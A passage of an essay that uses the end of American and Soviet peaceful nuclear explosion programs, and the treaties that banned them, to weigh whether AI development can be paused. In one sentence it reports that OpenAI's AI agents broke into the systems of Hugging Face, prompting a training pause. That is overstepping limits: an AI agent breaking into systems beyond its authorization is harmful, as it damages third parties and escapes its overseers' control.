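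The groups decided against a broader federal suit, partly because most critics were sure that Rio Blanco would fail. According to Environmental Law Reporter, they thought it worth letting the AEC go ahead, because a failed demonstration would end any plans for large-scale development. They also saw that the AEC had requested no further funding for fiscal 1974. Its spending on gas stimulation had already fallen from $6.8 million in 1972 to $6.0 million in 1973.

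The critics were right about Rio Blanco. A gas company official told GAO that the results were disappointing and had not advanced commercial development as people had hoped.

On November 5, 1974, Colorado voters added *Article 26* (1974) to the state constitution. It forbids anyone to set off a nuclear explosive in the state unless voters have first approved that detonation. A state official must also certify that enough non-state money is available to compensate everyone who might foreseeably be harmed. The measure passed with about 58 percent of the vote (399,818 to 291,284), according to Ballotpedia's *Colorado Amendment 10, Prohibit Nuclear Device Detonation Initiative (1974)*.

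Supporters argued that voters should decide something so important and could still approve explosions they found essential and safe. Opponents called the measure a moratorium in disguise. According to the Colorado Legislative Council's *An Analysis of 1974 Ballot Proposals* (1974), opponents reasoned that no company would invest in a project that first needed either a bill from the legislature or more than 50,000 signatures, and then a statewide vote. I think the opponents were right about the effect, and many supporters probably wanted it.

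Still, the vote came almost 18 months after the last Plowshare explosion. It also applied only to Colorado, which had about a third of the gas in the three basins. It did not bar the AEC from testing in Wyoming or Utah.

By 1976 the government had lost confidence as well. A representative of the Energy Research and Development Administration, which had taken over the AEC's research, told a conference on the future of petroleum and gas production that nuclear fracturing was "not commercially attractive" at that stage and that public acceptance was "downright hostile". The program officially closed in 1977. The Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Project Gasbuggy, a plowshare program* also reports that nobody had shown the wells could make money, and that environmental concerns and opposition to nuclear energy helped end the program.

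### The method that replaced it

Hydraulic fracturing was already common in easier rock. Engineers worried that water would make the sands and clays in the deep Rocky Mountain formations swell and block the gas, and they doubted that they could pump enough fluid so far down. Before fiscal 1974 the federal government had spent nothing on solving these problems, compared with about $33.7 million on nuclear stimulation.

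Critics said at the time that the government was backing the wrong method. One expert told a Senate subcommittee that he would give 10-to-1 odds on conventional techniques succeeding. Even the AEC conceded that a gas price high enough to justify nuclear explosives would probably also justify large-scale hydraulic fracturing.

The expert would have won his bet, because companies have since drilled extensively around the Rulison site using improved hydraulic fracturing. The government now monitors their wells in case the new cracks reach radioactive material left by the nuclear explosion.

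### Commercial failure or restraint?

The obvious objection to using the gas wells as a precedent is that they were abandoned because they failed commercially, not out of restraint. The wells lost money, the partners lost interest, and a better method became available.

Maas replies in the Verfassungsblog essay that such judgments owe a lot to hindsight. When a government drops a project because of risk or public pressure, later observers tend to assume that the project could never have worked and that officials knew it.

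Before Gasbuggy, *The Use of Nuclear Explosives in Oil and Gas Production* predicted that the technique should be standard practice "within a few years". Private firms spent about $46 million on it between 1965 and 1973. In hindsight, though, the plan for 29,680 nuclear explosions under the Rocky Mountains seems doomed.

The program was already in doubt before Colorado voted. Gasbuggy's forecast had failed by 1974, critics were predicting that Rio Blanco would fail too, and the AEC was hesitating over Wagon Wheel. Rulison would have lost almost all its money even if all its gas had been clean, so the ban on selling radioactive gas did not decide the outcome.

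So the objection mostly succeeds. Opposition made it harder to find out whether a series of explosions in one well could have done better, and without it the AEC might have tried. Not running that experiment was restraint of a sort, but the experiment had poor prospects. The gas was worth having, and people extracted it by another method.

### Maas's conditions, then and now

In 2022, before most people had used a chatbot, Maas judged that the conditions that favored past restraint were absent or weaker in AI.

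One condition is that the payoff is distant and uncertain. Nuclear gas clearly met it, since experts couldn't agree after about ten years of work on whether the cracks stayed open. AI partly meets it too. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026), OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion. Investors have kept funding AI anyway. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds that year. If lenders lose patience, development could slow for the same reason that gas companies lost interest in Plowshare.

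A related condition is that there is nothing profitable to sell during development. Plowshare never sold any gas, whereas OpenAI's revenue was running at about $50 billion a year at the end of November 2026, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). OpenAI is losing money, so it may yet disappoint its investors. But each new model can bring in revenue while its makers work on the next, so they don't have to wait for human-level AI to get something back.

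Public aversion is harder to compare, because people give up a tool they rely on much less readily than they refuse one they have never had. Coloradans who voted against nuclear explosions gave up nothing they were used to, since no home had ever burned the gas. Americans have voted against data centers, but many people who dislike the AI industry use its products. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists and found that nearly half used AI every day.

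The last condition is that a single institution owns the technology. By law, only the AEC could set off a nuclear explosive, and it could not sell that service commercially. Congress could therefore keep nuclear gas off the market by leaving the law unchanged. Members introduced bills to allow commercial sales in 1968, 1969 and 1972, but none passed.

AI development, by contrast, continues if governments do nothing. Several companies in the United States and China are building advanced systems, and some publish them for anyone to download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best downloadable model, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. No agency can end this work by declining to fund the next test. Governments, at least two of them rivals, would have to pass and enforce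 new laws.

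## The Soviet program and the treaties

The Soviet Union kept setting off peaceful nuclear explosions for 15 years after the last American one. If a rival's progress makes a technology impossible to give up, the United States should have resumed its own program. Much of what outsiders know about the Soviet program comes from Milo Nordyke, a Livermore scientist who had worked on Plowshare's craters. In *The Soviet Program for Peaceful Uses of Nuclear Explosions*, Nordyke (1996) pieced together the program's history from Russian publications, seismic records and conversations with Soviet weapons designers.

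### What the Soviet Union did with its explosions

Soviet officials at first attacked Plowshare. In 1958, while their government was campaigning for a complete test ban, their chief delegate to a Geneva conference on atomic energy called peaceful explosions a "cover" for continued bomb tests. The government changed course in the mid-1960s and set up its own program, "Nuclear Explosions for the National Economy".

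Between January 1965 and September 1988, the Soviet program carried out 122 explosions at 115 sites. *The Containment of Soviet Underground Nuclear Explosions* (Adushkin, 2001) notes that published counts range from 115 to 124, apparently because authors classify the tests differently. The American total of 27 includes tests done only to develop explosives, while Nordyke's Soviet total excludes such tests, so the gap between the programs was wider than the difference between these totals.

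| Purpose | Explosions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic surveys | 39 | Profiles of the rock 120 to 190 miles down |
| Storage cavities | 25 | Used by the gas industry, but water leaked into six |
| Oil and gas stimulation | 21 | Output up 40 to 80 percent in three oil projects, and about twentyfold in one gas field |
| Making heavy elements | 13 | No clear advantage over reactors |
| Reservoirs, a canal and dams | 10 | One working reservoir |
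| Sealing runaway gas wells | 5 | Four wells sealed |
| Other | 9 | Includes two deep waste-disposal sites that worked well |

For the first Soviet project, a reservoir, engineers set off a 140-kiloton nuclear explosive called Chagan in a dry riverbed in Kazakhstan in January 1965. It left a crater about 1,340 feet across and 330 feet deep, almost the same size as the Sedan crater. Meltwater filled it that spring, and the minister in charge of the nuclear weapons program was reportedly the first person to swim in it. Farmers were still watering cattle there in the 1990s. Soviet planners saw a need for more than 50 such reservoirs but never dug another.

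Soviet planners also hoped to send water from the north-flowing Pechora River to the shrinking Caspian Sea, using several hundred explosives to dig the middle 40 miles of a canal. In 1971 they tested the idea with three 15-kiloton charges in wet ground. The trench was wider than expected, but its banks slumped until it was only 30 to 50 feet deep. Weak ground had also spoiled the favored nuclear route in Panama. The Soviet government kept the canal in its plans for years, then largely abandoned it by the mid-1980s, after academics and officials objected to moving so much Arctic water south.

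Sealing gas wells was the most striking success. In December 1963 drillers lost control of a well at Urtabulak, in Uzbekistan, and it burned for almost three years. Engineers drilled a slanting hole to within about 115 feet of the well and set off a 30-kiloton explosive nearly 5,000 feet down. The explosion squeezed the well shut and put out the flame in 23 seconds.

The well had been losing about 424 million cubic feet of gas a day, almost as much as Rulison produced in all its testing. At the $0.18 per thousand cubic feet that American producers later received, this gas was worth about $76,000 a day. Eight days of saved gas would have covered the price of even the 2,000-kiloton explosive on the AEC's price list, excluding drilling costs. A nuclear explosive could therefore be well worth its price for stopping such a loss of gas, but the need arose only five times in 23 years.

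Gas stimulation also worked better in the Soviet Union than in the United States. At a Siberian field, a test well that had produced at most 177,000 cubic feet a day produced more than 3.5 million after a nearby explosion. Nordyke suggests that the limestone and dolomite there responded better than American shale, but the Soviet Union never used the method on an industrial scale. He suspects the same obstacles that stopped Plowshare: affecting the national supply would have taken a great many explosions, and people did not want fuel with any added radioactivity.

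Engineers made the storage cavities by setting off explosives in thick beds of salt. The cavities held gas condensate, a liquid fuel. At some fields it contained so much hydrogen sulfide that storing it on the surface required expensive corrosion-resistant tanks. Near Astrakhan, engineers made 15 cavities, but six that stood empty began to close up, and five of those filled with water. This was a serious fault because water dissolves the salt that traps the radioactive residue.

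### Contamination and the end of the program

Most of the deep explosions were contained at first, but radioactive gas escaped at 26 sites later, when crews drilled back in or put the sites to use. At one oil field in the Urals, radioactive cesium and strontium contaminated wells near the explosions. A Russian academician reported that the contamination had spread to some 65 production wells within about ten years, and the atomic energy ministry confirmed that regional refineries would not accept the oil. The worst immediate leak came from an explosion for a seismic survey in Siberia in 1978. Permafrost had melted around the hole, the seal failed, and measurable radioactivity traveled more than 90 miles over empty forest and tundra.

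The government seldom told residents what it was doing. In 1979, it set off a small explosive in a Ukrainian coal mine to reduce dangerous bursts of rock and gas, and did not inform the people who lived nearby. Newspapers began to publish such stories in the late 1980s, when censorship eased.

The last Soviet peaceful nuclear explosion took place in September 1988. A year later the Soviet Union stopped testing weapons, mainly to support its call for a worldwide ban, and apparently applied the same moratorium to civil explosions. Public anger does not seem to have caused the halt, though it would have made a restart difficult. Russia inherited more than 100 sites that must be restricted and monitored indefinitely.

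### What the United States lost by stopping

Soviet progress did not revive Plowshare. The Soviet Union carried out 21 of its 25 storage explosions between 1980 and 1984, after the American program had closed. American diplomats had already tried to get the Soviets to stop too. In the test-ban talks that began in 1977, they refused to consider any exemption for peaceful explosions.

If anything, American plans encouraged Soviet ones. Nordyke thinks the Pechora canal scheme may have been partly a response to American plans for Panama. In 1969 the Soviet Union proposed technical talks with Plowshare's scientists, partly to find a reading of the Limited Test Ban Treaty that would allow both countries to dig large canals with nuclear explosives.

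The United States gave up little of value by stopping Plowshare. Nordyke thinks American drillers might have sealed the burning wells by conventional means. The storage cavities leaked. Gas companies later opened the tight rock of the Rockies with hydraulic fracturing. Stopping Plowshare also didn't weaken the country's defenses, since the United States went on testing nuclear weapons until 1992.

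Plowshare therefore shows that a country can give up a technology while its rival keeps developing it. But the Soviet Union's lead brought it little that the United States needed, so the case does little to weaken the inevitability claim, which concerns valuable technologies.

### Why nobody could tell a peaceful explosive from a weapon

A seismometer can show where an explosion happened and roughly how large it was, but not its purpose. When debris from Chagan, an explosion used to create a reservoir, reached Japan, the American government thought it came from a weapons test that had leaked. The Soviet Union described three later explosions east of the Caspian as reservoir experiments, but according to unconfirmed Russian newspaper reports, the military was looking for a place to test megaton weapons. Nordyke finds this consistent with the history of Soviet testing.

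Designers of excavation explosives could learn how to build better weapons even if their intentions were purely peaceful, because reducing fallout required them to get more of the energy from fusion and less from fission. Banning measuring instruments would have done little to prevent this, since the designers could judge whether a new idea had worked from the size of the explosion or a few specks of its debris.

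From 1958 to 1961, negotiators looked for a way to allow civil nuclear explosions without letting countries use them to test new designs. The United States proposed that each side put existing explosives into a guarded stockpile for civil projects. Alternatively, a country could use a new explosive if it let the others inspect the device and its detailed drawings. The stockpile would have limited Plowshare to old and relatively dirty explosives, while inspection would have revealed American designs to the Soviet Union. The United States nevertheless accepted full disclosure in March 1961, but the talks failed before either side had to show anything.

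### From a promise to a ban

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire any nuclear explosive device, whatever its purpose. In return, Article V promised them the "potential benefits" of peaceful nuclear explosions, which the nuclear powers would supply without discrimination. The United States had suggested the article to win over reluctant countries such as India, Argentina and Brazil. American officials later studied possible canals in Thailand and Egypt with the two governments, but no country ever received an explosion under Article V.

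India did not join the treaty. On May 18, 1974, it exploded a nuclear device under the Rajasthan desert and, using Plowshare's vocabulary, called it a peaceful nuclear explosion. The plutonium came from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. Canada ended its nuclear cooperation with India, and exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to control sales of nuclear technology. Raja Ramanna, the physicist who led the work, said in 1997 that the device had been a bomb.

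Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union were deciding how to fit civil explosions into a new limit of 150 kilotons on weapons tests. The Soviet Union wanted a looser limit for its canal. The Peaceful Nuclear Explosions Treaty, signed in 1976, kept the limit for a single explosion but allowed groups with a combined energy of up to 1,500 kilotons. The largest detonation planned for Panama had been more than seven times the group limit. The treaty also provided for observers from the other country at the site, a first for an American arms control agreement. Neither country ever carried out an explosion large enough to require observers.

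A complete ban took another 20 years. During talks in 1977, Soviet negotiators privately suggested that each country use the other's explosives, or that the two build them together. The Americans showed little interest. Within two weeks the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, offered to suspend peaceful explosions for as long as a test ban lasted, but the talks broke down over other issues and the Soviet program continued.

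When negotiations resumed in 1994, China became the main defender of peaceful explosions, though it had never shown interest in them. It conceded on June 6, 1996, and asked instead for a later conference to reconsider the question. Nordyke notes that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, signed that September, bans all nuclear explosions, including peaceful ones. Its review clause lets any member ask a conference to consider allowing peaceful explosions, but the conference would have to agree by consensus and then recommend an amendment that ruled out any military benefit.

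That conference would normally meet ten years after the treaty takes effect. As of 2026 the treaty is still not in force, because 44 named countries must ratify it first. The United States and China signed but never ratified it. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Peaceful nuclear explosions have nonetheless stopped everywhere.

The United States closed its program first, the Soviet Union followed about a decade later, and the ban came last. This order may interest people who want to slow AI. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* similarly suggests that it may be good to begin with domestic regulation instead of waiting for an international agreement. Acting first is much easier to accept when a country has little to lose if its rival continues alone.

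### What an AI lead is worth

Few AI developers think their country can safely give up AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, favors slowing down but considers a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Commercial hopes are also high, and Karpf reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. In 2017, China's government set a goal of making the country the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030.

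In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but doubts that anyone has shown what a lead in AI would bring. Bauschard asks how a slightly better model would produce military domination, and why it should matter more than factories, energy or alliances.

These are the right questions, but a race depends on what the rivals believe. The AEC believed in cheap canals for more than a decade, until its tests and surveys gave it reasons to doubt them. So far, each generation of AI models has instead given governments and investors more reason to expect something from the next.

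### Stopping an invention and stopping its spread

*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay by Jeffrey Heninger of AI Impacts, offers a different reason to think that one country's restraint can matter. It argues that regulation can prevent innovation much more easily than it can stop a finished technology from spreading. Most new work in an industry happens in clusters in one or a few cities, and these clusters need skilled people, capital and the prospect of profit. If regulation destroys a cluster, another usually does not form abroad. Copying a finished technology is easier because the copier already has a design and knows that it works. American rules on nuclear power thus seem to have slowed reactor research worldwide, and countries that build reactors today still use types developed before 1970.

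The Soviet program partly supports this. Its scientists started seven years after Plowshare was announced and borrowed freely from American experience with craters and salt cavities. But they also invented their own uses, including sealing gas wells, and their work continued after the American cluster closed. Heninger lists nuclear explosions in construction among technologies "proposed but not developed", which overlooks the reservoir the Soviets built this way at Chagan.

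If the argument holds for AI, a halt in the United States would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have fewer advances to copy. Heninger adds that only a few companies can make some of the necessary hardware, and that training a leading model takes so much computing power that governments could track it.

Competition is the main reason for doubt. Heninger concedes that AI research is easy to do remotely and that a finished system can be transferred as software. A commenter on *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* on the forum LessWrong argued that politicians would find AI harder to restrain than nuclear power because its profits arrive within a few years. Another pointed out that the essay omitted failed bans. China's position in 2026 strengthens the objection, because a country only months behind, unlike one years behind, probably has the people and machines to continue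 without someone to copy. An American halt might then slow China for a while, but the United States might still lose its lead.

### Pauses by private companies

Companies within one country face the same problem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares AI labs to players in a game where each gains by pressing ahead whatever the others do, even if all would be better off slowing down together. The AEC never faced this problem at home because it had a legal monopoly.

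Even so, companies have paused. OpenAI temporarily stopped training in 2026 after its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In November, Anthropic announced that it had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve its security and alignment (how reliably the model behaves as intended). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement, in which Anthropic said that no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

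This is real restraint at some commercial cost, and it contradicts the strict view that no competitor can risk waiting. It is also short enough for Anthropic to keep its place, and a longer pause by one company would be harder to justify. By Fudan University's account, Anthropic argued in an earlier report that a laboratory that stopped alone would fall behind without achieving its safety aims. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of improvised slowdowns. Karpf objects to letting AI companies regulate themselves at all, especially on a plan from the company now winning the race.

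### Checking that others have stopped

Nuclear explosions are among the easier activities to monitor, but outsiders still made mistakes about the Soviet ones. The world's seismic networks missed several small explosions in an oil field, and the formula analysts used for years overestimated the energy of most of the others, some by a factor of ten. AI training is harder to monitor because it produces no shock wave and data centers look much alike from outside.

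Inspectors would therefore have to go inside. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposes, as a first step, giving outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, much as some bank supervisors work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic has begun to do this. Such access could show that one willing company is keeping its promises, but Amodei acknowledges that checking an authoritarian government would be much harder. The blueprint problem of 1959 would also return, because an inspector who sees enough to confirm a halt may learn how to build the system.

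The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty banned every nuclear explosion, so nobody had to judge whether one was peaceful. Governments could likewise ban all AI training above a certain size, whether for medicine or for war. However, countries lost almost nothing by giving up civil nuclear explosions in 1996, whereas AI developers sell their products for civil uses.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have taken only small steps together. Amodei mentions a new hotline between them for reporting AI incidents. Neither country signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, 2026. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketleri yapay zeka güvenliğine ilişkin bildiri imzaladı* (2026), six countries signed it: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Ten companies also signed, including OpenAI and Anthropic.

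The text of the Paris Call, published in Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), begins by affirming a shared interest in building advanced AI that is "widely available to all". The companies promised shutdown mechanisms, but the French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Even with stronger terms, the Call would not have bound the two countries whose rivalry matters most, whereas both superpowers signed the 1976 treaty.
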